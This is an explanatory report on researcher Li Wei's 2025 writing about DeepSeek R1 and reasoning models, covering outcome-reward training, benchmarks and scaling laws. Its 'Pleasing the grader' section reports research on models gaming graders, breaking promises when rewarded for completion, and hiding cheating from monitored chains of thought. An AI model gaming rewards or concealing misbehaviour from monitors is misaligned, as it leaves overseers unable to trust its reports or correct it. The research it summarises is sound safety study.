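# Li Wei on DeepSeek R1 and reasoning models

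## Who Li Wei is and what he was writing about

Li Wei, who writes under the pen name 立委 (Liwei), is a language-technology researcher and a former vice president of engineering for the large language model team at Mobvoi, an AI company in Beijing. In February 2025 he published two texts about reasoning models, covering o1 from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, piece by piece. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering.

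He wrote as an outsider to both DeepSeek and OpenAI. His knowledge of R1's training came from DeepSeek's published papers, and like nearly everyone else, he could only guess at OpenAI's methods.

### The author and his two texts

Many researchers are called Wei Li, so the name on a paper doesn't show that this Li Wei wrote it. The computer-science bibliography dblp numbers them, and its page for *Wei Li 0101* has a note telling readers not to confuse that person with Wei Li 0232. There is better evidence for his position at Mobvoi, which is given for "Dr. Wei Li" in the introduction to 立委's *True Story Behind DeepSeek* (2025), an interview that he posted himself. Neither of the two texts describes his earlier career, though he recalls in the interview that he was already absorbed in OpenAI's GPT-3 before ChatGPT made the subject famous.

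Mobvoi became known for voice technology. In *How a former Google scientist is trying to ride the wave*, Qu describes it as one of many Chinese start-ups that rushed into large language models after ChatGPT's success, and reports the launch of its own model, Xuliehouzi (roughly "Sequencing Monkey"). The former Google scientist is Mobvoi's founder, Li Zhifei, a different person from Li Wei with the same surname.

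Li posted both texts, in English, in the developer community of Tencent Cloud, a Chinese cloud-computing service. The earlier one, 立委's *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?* (2025), is an argued essay dated 14 February 2025. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes between the question and the answer. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's performance and the amount of data, model size or computation. Li was replying to an article by Zhang Junlin, whom he calls a friend, on what R1 meant for the future of such laws. The ideas at the start of the essay are not Li's own, because he begins his argument only after a summary of the discussion by a "Professor Bai" and a remark by a "Dr. Lu".

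The other text is an edited transcript of a livestream by InfoQ, a news outlet for software developers. Li posted it on 16 February, about a day after the essay. He gives no date for the livestream, but he speaks of R1's breakthrough after the Chinese New Year, which fell on 29 January, so the livestream must have taken place in the two and a half weeks before he posted the transcript. The conversation ranges from R1's training to classical Chinese poetry and the future of work, and Li is less precise in it than in the essay. When the interviewer mentions 100 million users in a week, Li says "hundreds of millions" in his answer. He heard some of what he reports about training from programmer friends. Where the two texts disagree, the essay is probably the better guide to what he thought on reflection.

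These two texts are this report's only sources for Li's view of o1. He wrote both after R1 appeared, and he mostly discusses o1 as the model R1 caught up with.

### A direct answer and a chain of thought

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 39 pencils. How many are left? A model that answers directly has to produce "369" straight after the question. A model that uses a chain of thought (CoT) might first write that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 and 408 − 39 = 369, and then give its answer. Li describes this as a change from "query + answer" to "query + CoT + answer".

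Writing the steps down helps because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. A model that answers directly has to do the whole calculation before it writes the answer, while one that has already written down the 408 only has to do a plain subtraction. *Mark Chen 演講筆記 teaching GPTs to reason* (NTU CSIE, 2024), a student's notes on a November 2024 talk by OpenAI's Mark Chen, describes this as a smaller "mental load per token". The student's own explanation is that a model may not have seen a given pair of numbers in word problems often enough to have memorized the result, whereas ordinary subtraction is fairly easy to learn.

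Users could already get a chain of thought from older models by asking them to think step by step, but o1 and R1 are trained to produce one. According to a December 2024 post in ihower.tw's collection of notes on o1, the chain of thought in the newer models depends on the model's ability rather than on how skilfully the user writes the request.

None of this settles whether the model "reasons" in any deeper sense. In *Reasoning LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, Po (2026) quotes a modest definition from Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, who defines reasoning as the presence of intermediate tokens between the question and the final answer. Under that definition, the steps could count as reasoning even if they were wrong or quite unlike anything a person would do.

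Real chains are also much longer and messier than the pencil example. OpenAI published one in which a model has to decode a secret message, given one coded phrase and its solution. The model miscounts letters, tries taking every other letter, tries adding up the letters' positions in the alphabet, and considers an anagram. Eventually it finds that each pair of coded letters stands for the letter halfway between them. For example, "o" is the 15th letter and "y" is the 25th, so together they stand for the 20th, "t". Later it miscounts a 20-letter word as 22 letters, ends up with one left over, counts again and carries on. The decoded message is that there are three R's in "strawberry".

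Li usually calls this "slow thinking", or System 2. *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs using Reinforced Learning* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts quick intuition with deliberate effort. Li uses the term, but he argues in the essay that R1 still produces one token after another, as older models did, so the slowness is partly an appearance.

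### How a model learns

In the interview, Li divides a model's life into pre-training, post-training and a "reasoning phase", by which he means the time after release, when people use the model. English speakers more often call this last phase "inference", as Li does in the essay. The Chinese word 推理 can mean either "reasoning" or "inference", which may explain the mix-up.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Given "the cat chases the", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Li uses nearly the same sentence to explain why such a simple exercise teaches a model so much. To predict text about cats and mice well, a model has to learn something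 about species, predators and prey, movement, and who does what to whom. In Li's view, the model compresses the knowledge behind the text rather than storing the text itself like a database. Because many kinds of facts combine in many ways, he thinks models keep learning from new text long after it starts to look repetitive.

The result is a base model, which for R1 was DeepSeek-V3-Base. It can continue almost any text fluently, but if someone types in a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering.

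Post-training turns a pre-trained model into something people can use. It traditionally begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. For the pencil problem, somebody would supply the question and a good worked solution, and training would make the model more likely to produce that solution. This works much like pre-training, but uses a small, carefully chosen set of texts. The drawback is that somebody has to produce the examples.

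In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training program adjusts it towards those that score well. *DeepLearning.AI*'s account, *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, describes this as rewarding or punishing a model for what it does. Suppose the model writes ten solutions to the pencil problem and six arrive at 369. The program makes solutions like those six more probable and solutions like the other four less probable. Nobody has to write a worked solution, but a person or program has to score the attempts.

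Before o1, the scores used to train language models mostly reflected human taste. People compared answers and said which they preferred, and companies trained their models to produce the preferred kind. Li recalls that OpenAI used this method early on, and that Meta later replaced the standard algorithm for it with a simpler one, direct preference optimisation, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. He says Meta switched because, like many others, it had struggled with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a program can score answers instead, by checking them against the known result or running the code. DeepSeek used this kind of scoring to build R1-Zero, the experimental model that Li most admired.

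Li reports that his programmer friends got better results from reinforcement learning than from fine-tuning, the other kind of post-training, but needed far more computation. He gives no figures, so the evidence is anecdotal, but the claim is plausible. Worked examples are always scarce, as he points out, while a model can generate as many attempts as its owner will pay for.

Training for reasoning is added to these general steps. According to Ahead of AI, a machine learning newsletter, this training specialises models for puzzles, advanced mathematics and difficult coding, but has its own drawbacks and does not replace other uses of language models.

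### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks before Li's essay. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports that, according to DeepSeek's own paper, R1 beat o1 on several tests of mathematics and reasoning. Li says that before R1, o1 was the only reasoning model and seemed out of reach. That makes the field sound emptier than it was, since *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* covers both R1 and Kimi k1.5, another new model that had learned to improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

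Li says in the interview that companies turned to reasoning because pre-training had used up nearly all the good natural text, so bigger models were bringing smaller gains. He cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had declared the era of pre-training over, and the delay of GPT-5, on which OpenAI had reportedly used enormous amounts of computation for limited returns. Companies needed another way to grow, and they found it by giving models more time to think before answering.

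This is surely partly right, but the dates fit only loosely. Rumours of Q*, the OpenAI project that became o1, were circulating in November 2023, and Li begins his history of reasoning models with it. Sutskever's best-known remarks on the end of pre-training came in December 2024, three months after the preview of o1. So the shortage of text may better explain why other companies were so eager to follow than why OpenAI started. The delay of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is also weak evidence, since products run late for many reasons.

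A shortage also cannot explain why the new method *worked*. According to RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the ideas behind it were older than o1. By its account, the tools for reinforcement learning had since become more stable and base models had become good enough, which several sources place at around 2024. Li makes a similar point when he says that R1's reasoning stays on track because its base model had already learned to write coherently.

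His two texts also differ somewhat on pre-training. In the interview he says that it may have "hit a wall". In the essay he writes that its scaling laws have held up well, and the doubts he expresses there are about reasoning. Both views could be right if more good text would still improve models but little more is available. Li does not say this explicitly.

The other half of his account is about secrecy. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible without explaining how to build one, and in Li's words it "deliberately created mystique" around the chains of thought. He says Google and Anthropic were quietly exploring reasoning models too, and other teams knew very little. Zhang Junlin, to whom Li was replying in his essay, had tried to work out o1's design from the outside. Many developers assumed they would need large amounts of process data (examples showing a model each step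 of good reasoning). This put them off, because such data is hard to get.

It is hard to say how far OpenAI was responsible for that assumption. Li attributes to the company an "implied stance" that reasoning needs step-by-step supervision, but he also suspects that it may have known better and kept quiet. Both are guesses, since he had no view inside the company. The secrecy was not total, as the published chain of thought about the strawberry shows, but a finished chain reveals very little about the training that produced it, which is what other developers wanted to copy.

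Li's central claim about R1 is that a model can learn to reason when its training scores only the final answers, not the steps. He doubts that longer and longer chains of thought will keep bringing gains, because each added step makes the user wait longer. He considers DeepSeek's openness about its models and methods the company's greatest achievement, because it showed other teams how to enter a field that a handful of companies had kept to themselves.

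## Learning to reason from final answers alone

DeepSeek trained its experimental model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic without showing it any worked solutions. The model still learned to write long chains of thought and to go back and correct them. It needed only an outcome reward, a score that depends on the final answer. 立委 calls the result revolutionary because it didn't require process supervision, training that judges each step of the reasoning.

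Li argues that in mathematics and coding, people already have the question and the correct answer, and only the reasoning between them is missing. A model can write its own reasoning, and a program can reward the attempts that reach the correct answer. Li compares this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself without studying human games, and he traces R1-Zero's name to it.

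A model rewarded only for its final answer might reason in any way at all before reaching it, a problem Li compares to flying a kite on a single string. He responds that the base model could already write coherently before this training. He admits that coherence isn't the same as logic, but says it rules out the most erratic reasoning.

### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The training program gives the model a question and tells it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model writes 16 separate responses. In mathematics, a response with the right final answer earns 1 and any other earns 0. Responses also earn a format reward for using the tags correctly. The score doesn't depend on whether the steps make sense, so a response that reaches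 369 in the pencil problem through faulty reasoning earns as much as one that reasons correctly.

The program then compares each response with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and all 16 follow the format, so the format reward makes no difference. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. These advantages set the direction and strength of the adjustment to the model. If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a correct response changes the model more when correct responses are rarer.

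If none of the 16 answers is correct, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that problem. This supports Li's point about the base model better than his own explanation does. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. For a model that solves it once in a thousand tries, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the computation spent on the problem is wasted. The base model therefore has to get some answers right, as well as write coherently.

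Two other parts of the algorithm keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of a response. The other is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network instead of using a group average. This network, usually about as large as the model itself, predicts the eventual reward from a partial response. That is very hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO came close to the new algorithm after careful tuning, so the new algorithm's advantages are mostly lower training cost and convenience.

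Each training step covered 32 questions and 512 responses, so DeepSeek's 10,400 steps produced more than five million responses. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the version of the paper available when Li wrote. The final figure in the revised version is 77.9%, probably because that version covers a longer run.

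The responses also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues' claim that the model developed this longer thinking purely by itself is mostly fair, but they doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and report that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The use of "wait" also rose sharply at around the same time.

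### R1's four stages and its scores

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it offered to the public, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand chains of thought. Most of this material began as correct R1-Zero output, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a more natural style.
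2. Reinforcement learning followed, much as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. The resulting model wrote many responses, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones. It fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 of these, plus 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with general requests, for which other models scored helpfulness and safety.

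According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, scores from another model are workable only once the earlier training stages have made the reasoning solid.

Guo and colleagues report these results, in per cent except for the Codeforces rating:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
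| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical coding) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Li's claim that R1 reproduced o1's capabilities is right for mathematics and contest programming, but R1 was behind o1 on science, practical coding and factual recall.

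R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on the science test and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). These results give some support to DeepSeek's suspicion that human-style reasoning can limit a model. But R1-Zero scored 12.2% on practical coding, which shows why DeepSeek didn't release it as the product.

R1, the model that the public used, is a weaker example of Li's thesis than R1-Zero because its reasoning steps had a fair amount of supervision. Annotators rewrote the chains of thought that it first learned from, the language reward applied to its reasoning, and the safety scorer evaluated the reasoning as well as the answer. Li's claim that "result-based control alone" can produce a top-tier reasoning model rests on R1-Zero's performance on problems with checkable answers.

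### What people supplied

The comparison with AlphaZero is only partly right. AlphaZero needed little more than the rules of the game, which determined who had won, and it played against a copy of itself that improved as it did. R1-Zero couldn't create its own problems, so DeepSeek had to supply them. Its collection included 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science. Apart from some machine-made logic puzzles, the problems came largely from people, as did most of the answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

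AlphaZero began with random play, while R1-Zero began with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Guo and colleagues say that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already been exposed to many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. In this respect, R1-Zero is closer to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which was trained on human games before it played against itself.

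Li partly concedes the point, saying that from a distance the set-up is "typical end-to-end supervised learning", since both the questions and the answers are fixed. The comparison does hold for the part he cares about most, because the model wrote its own chains of thought during reinforcement learning.

His remark about OpenAI's "implied stance" also has some basis. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process supervision beat outcome supervision on difficult mathematics problems, and they released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Other developers could easily have concluded that they needed such data. But the researchers were training a model to pick the best of many solutions, and they deliberately left reinforcement learning of the model that wrote the solutions for later. They showed that judging steps helped with picking solutions,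 which doesn't establish that reasoning requires it. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it credited large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't explain how it scored the attempts, so we can't tell from the announcement whether it judged individual steps.

R1-Zero also doesn't show that process supervision is useless. Guo and colleagues avoided using neural networks to score either the steps or the outcomes of reasoning problems, because in large training runs a model learns to exploit the networks' mistakes. A more reliable way to score steps might still help. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that rewarding the steps made the reasoning sounder and reduced cheating on artificial problems where a program could check every step.

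### Does the reasoning stay on track?

When the InfoQ interviewer asked whether a model might suddenly start writing poetry in the middle of coding, Li said the chance was practically zero. Nothing in DeepSeek's paper contradicts him, but R1-Zero did go off track in a milder way by mixing languages. This is awkward for Li's explanation, which credits the base model with keeping the reasoning coherent, because Guo and colleagues trace the mixing to that model's training on mostly Chinese and English text. The mixing seems to have been more of a problem for readers than for the answers. In a test on a smaller model, rewarding the model for keeping to one language left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

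A result from Vectara, a company that sells AI tools for working with documents, looks more damaging. For *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, the company had both models summarise articles and looked for claims that the articles didn't support. Its own detection program found them in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. When the company used pairs of general language models as judges, R1 was still worse, but the rates were only about 3–4% for R1 and 2–3% for V3.

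Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, suggests the gap is even less serious. Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries in which the program had faulted one model and cleared the other. They found unsupported claims in 46 of R1's summaries, but 33 of those were harmless, such as describing a television show as South Korean when the article hadn't mentioned the country. The other 13 were more serious, compared with 12 such cases for V3. When Vectara gave R1's chains of thought to V3, V3's error rate fell to 3.3%. R1 apparently tends to add things that nobody asked for, which is a nuisance in a summary but is weak evidence about whether its reasoning wanders.

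### New ability, or ability drawn out?

Li says R1-Zero showed that machines "can indeed autonomously learn", but this doesn't settle what R1-Zero learned. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve problems that had been beyond it, or it may have made the model reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning, varying the number of tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up when given many tries, and often solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

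Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the chains of thought and found valid reasoning, so luck can't be the whole explanation. Still, their models were much smaller than R1-Zero, so the result may not fully apply to it.

R1's first stage supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning on only a few thousand examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for R1-Zero at the start of its training. A few thousand examples seem far too few to teach that much mathematics, but enough to show a model how to use what it already knows.

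The group-relative formula also explains why drawing out existing abilities is easy, since it can only strengthen responses that the model already writes. New abilities can still appear, because as a model becomes reliable on one kind of problem, its attempts at harder problems improve, and solutions that were once very rare may begin to turn up. *On the Interplay* tested this on models whose pre-training the researchers fully controlled. Reinforcement learning added real ability when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This is probably the best answer so far, and it is close to the view of Guo and colleagues, who write of "unlocking" the potential of a pre-trained model, a more modest claim than Li's.

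### Pleasing the grader

Training with an outcome reward teaches a model to do whatever scores well. When a program compares the model's number with the correct one, scoring well is nearly the same as being right. A grader that can be fooled is more likely to give bad answers high scores. DeepSeek had this problem with the model that scored R1's helpfulness. The scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

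*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of a deeper version of the problem. The researchers studied versions of o3, a successor to o1, from different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

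So as training went on, the model's behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and o3's training was surely broader than R1-Zero's, which used only checkable problems. But a later DeepSeek model behaves similarly. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affect whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task, meaning that it pursues the score instead of the task's purpose. These findings don't refute Li's claim that final answers are enough to teach reasoning, but they suggest that final answers can teach other things too.

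Developers could instead supervise the steps and penalise any chain of thought that mentions cheating. Google did this by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this to illustrate why the company doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. In a small training run, unconnected with any released model, language about cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

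Google's reason for leaving the steps alone differs from Li's. Li cited the difficulty of getting process data, while Google is concerned that supervision can make a chain of thought less honest, and so less useful to people checking for misbehaviour. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it launched o1, saying that it couldn't train its policies or users' preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor it. This seems inconsistent with the stance Li attributes to the company. If Google and OpenAI are right, R1-Zero's untidy reasoning may have been better evidence of what the model was doing than R1's, which DeepSeek had edited for style and scored for safety.

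## Li's doubts about a scaling law for reasoning

In his essay, Li accepts that pre-training has a durable scaling law but questions whether reasoning has one. His main reason is that a longer chain of thought delays the answer to every question, whereas a company can take months to pre-train a model before anyone uses it.

### Why more text keeps helping

Li thinks that models keep learning from new text because many kinds of facts combine in many ways, and the number of combinations does grow quickly. If writers could combine 1,000 kinds of actor with 200 actions, 1,000 objects and 100 settings, there would be 20 billion possible events, far more than any library describes. A sentence about a new event can still help the model learn the general pattern.

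This explains why more text helps, but not how much. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how many tokens it is trained on. By this formula, going from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.032. Doubling the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train R1's base model would lower it by only about 0.015. So diminishing returns are part of the scaling law and don't show that it has failed.

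The essay credits pre-training scaling with "considerable sustainability", but in the interview 立委 suspects a wall. In a short follow-up of 3 March, *The Three-Stage Scaling Laws Large Language Models* (2025), he writes that the pre-training laws "appear to have plateaued", and links this to a consensus that formed after Sutskever's remarks. *Does Scaling Law Still Hold for Grok 3?*, by a writer who signs as Architect, suggests a way to reconcile these views: when new data runs short, the curve flattens but the law doesn't break. The last term in the formula stops shrinking, but a larger model can still reduce the middle one.

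This makes Li's position consistent but somewhat weakens his argument. If the law holds but the text is running out, pre-training also has a practical limit. Li judges pre-training by whether its law holds in principle, but reasoning by whether users will put up with it in practice. The two look more alike than he allows when judged by the same standard.

### Three curves or two?

An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off. A common formula for it is y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Well before the midpoint, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so the ceiling is very hard to estimate from early measurements. The preview of o1 was only five months old when Li wrote, too soon for anyone to estimate the ceiling for reasoning models with confidence.

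Much of the essay's discussion of S-curves comes from Li's colleagues. In a summary, Professor Bai says that endless growth is physically impossible and describes successive curves for language, common sense and logical reasoning, with each kind of knowledge rarer in natural text than the one before. Bai argues that by the logic stage, learning from ordinary text takes too much computation, and reinforcement learning on synthetic data makes more sense. Dr. Lu complains that people now use "scaling law" for too many things, and observes that S-curves usually describe one technology taking over from another.

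Li reports that Zhang Junlin's three curves instead correspond to stages of a model's training and use: pre-training, reinforcement learning in post-training, and test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering). *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, by the chipmaker Nvidia, gives much the same list. Li himself thinks post-training and test-time compute probably share a single curve. R1 learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, so in his view the longer answers result from that training and are not another source of improvement.

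He has some support. R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training, and *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats test-time compute as one of three kinds of post-training scaling. But extra computation can also help a model that has had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. In majority voting, for example, the model answers the same question many times and a program picks the most common answer. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), this raised the score of Minerva, a 2022 Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems.

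How much voting helps depends on the training. In DeepSeek's tests on AIME 2024, 64 votes raised OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, and R1-Zero from 71.0% to 86.7%. OpenAI's o1 announcement charted accuracy against each kind of computation separately, and it rose with both. Li was right that the curves aren't independent, but merging them obscures developers' choice between training a model for longer and letting it work for longer on each question.

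### A habit learned in training

Li considers R1's slow thinking partly an appearance. A user can switch on the "deepthink" mode but can't improve the reasoning by giving R1 more time, because it follows a pattern it acquired in training. AlphaGo, by contrast, explored many possible continuations before each move, and could explore more if it had longer. Search made a large difference to the playing strength of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind rated at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

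Li is right that R1 has no such search. Guo and colleagues tried to add one and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a Go position can, and they couldn't train a good enough model to judge which partial solutions were promising. Li mentions beam search, which keeps several partial texts going at once, as a possible exception, but it favours probable text, which may not be correct.

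The problem is his inference from this. A fixed habit can still produce different amounts of work, just as a person with a fixed method for long division writes more lines for longer numbers. Guo and colleagues found that, on a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A single chain of reasoning can also contain a kind of search. When o1 worked on the coded message about strawberries, it tried several methods and dropped the ones that failed, although no outside program managed the search.

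The extra steps let a model do more computation, even though it writes them one token at a time. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers (61 in DeepSeek-V3). If it had to track five cups through a thousand swaps and answer at once, those layers would have to handle the whole sequence. Writing down the new order after each swap lets it go through all the layers again for the next one.

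Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A transformer can solve the cup problem for sequences of every length if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length, but not if it answers at once, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for "feasible". The theorems show what some transformer could do, not what DeepSeek's training produced, but they directly answer Li's suggestion that the chain leaves a model's "fast thinking" fundamentally unchanged.

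### Does a scaling law need a dial?

Li concludes from the lack of user control that "we can't really talk about a test time scaling law". This doesn't follow. A scaling law relates two measured quantities, and someone has to be able to vary one of them, but it needn't be the user. Users can't change how much text DeepSeek trained R1 on either, yet Li accepts a scaling law for pre-training.

Developers could already vary test-time compute when Li wrote his essay. One way was majority voting, which was in the R1 paper he praised. Two weeks before the essay, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) described a cruder method in *s1*. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked examples, and whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%. On the day *s1* appeared, OpenAI released o3-mini with low, medium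 and high effort settings, and reported AIME scores of 60.0% at low effort and 87.3% at high. These settings gave developers the kind of control Li said was missing, although R1 itself didn't have it.

His doubts about how far such methods can go have held up better. According to the slides from Stanford, voting stops helping before 100 samples. If a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, a vote will almost always find the right answer. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong one 45% of the time, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Voting therefore can't raise accuracy above the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the gains from forced reasoning also levelled off, and that a model could end up repeating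 itself if they kept stopping it from finishing.

The most direct evidence on R1 comes from Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They had R1 attempt the same competition problems many times and grouped the attempts by length. Accuracy tended to rise with length up to a point and then fall, and the best length differed from problem to problem. As Li would have expected, R1 also failed to keep to a reasoning length requested in the prompt.

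This finding is good evidence that longer reasoning is not always better, but weaker evidence that extra length *causes* errors. An early mistake may instead cause the extra length, because the model keeps searching for a solution. Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for differences in difficulty between problems, but it does not rule out this explanation. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the length themselves. The *s1* experiment did this, and the extra reasoning helped for a while before the gains ran out.

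### What waiting costs

Li's strongest point is that a chat service can't keep multiplying its response time. Suppose a model writes 30 tokens a second. A 300-token answer takes 10 seconds, but if the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes 343 seconds, or nearly six minutes. Many people would wait that long for a hard proof, but few would for a recipe. Although Li offers no data on users' patience, he hardly needs any to make this point.

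Reasoning also raises the bill. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the direct answer costs 0.06 cents and the reasoned one about 2 cents. For a service that gives a million answers a day, that is the difference between roughly $219,000 and $7.5 million a year. A company pays for training only once, so the training cost per answer halves when the number of answers doubles, but it pays for reasoning on every query.

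Two things make this less of a problem. First, a company can run 64 attempts at once, so although voting multiplies the bill by 64, the user waits only for the slowest attempt. Second, a company can reuse its models' responses as training data. DeepSeek did this when it fine-tuned R1 on an earlier version's responses, so some of the computation used for answering also helped train the next model.

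Li soon changed his mind about patience. In the follow-up of 3 March, he repeats that he has seen no real test-time scaling because nobody can control how long a model works, and says that Zhang agreed. He then describes trying OpenAI's deep research feature, which asks the user a few questions, searches for sources and writes a report. It could take up to 10 minutes instead of the usual one or two, and he thought the results were different enough to count as a "precursor of test time scaling". He also imagines models spending hours or days on projects that would take human researchers months or years.

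His evidence for this was shaky. He believed he was comparing the same model, o3-mini, with and without deep research, but OpenAI had said that deep research ran on a version of the larger o3. Deep research also read web pages, so the extra time can't explain all of the improvement. His observation about waiting seems right. People who hand over a whole task can do something else in the meantime, and ten minutes is not long to wait for a research report.

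### A week on the Riemann hypothesis

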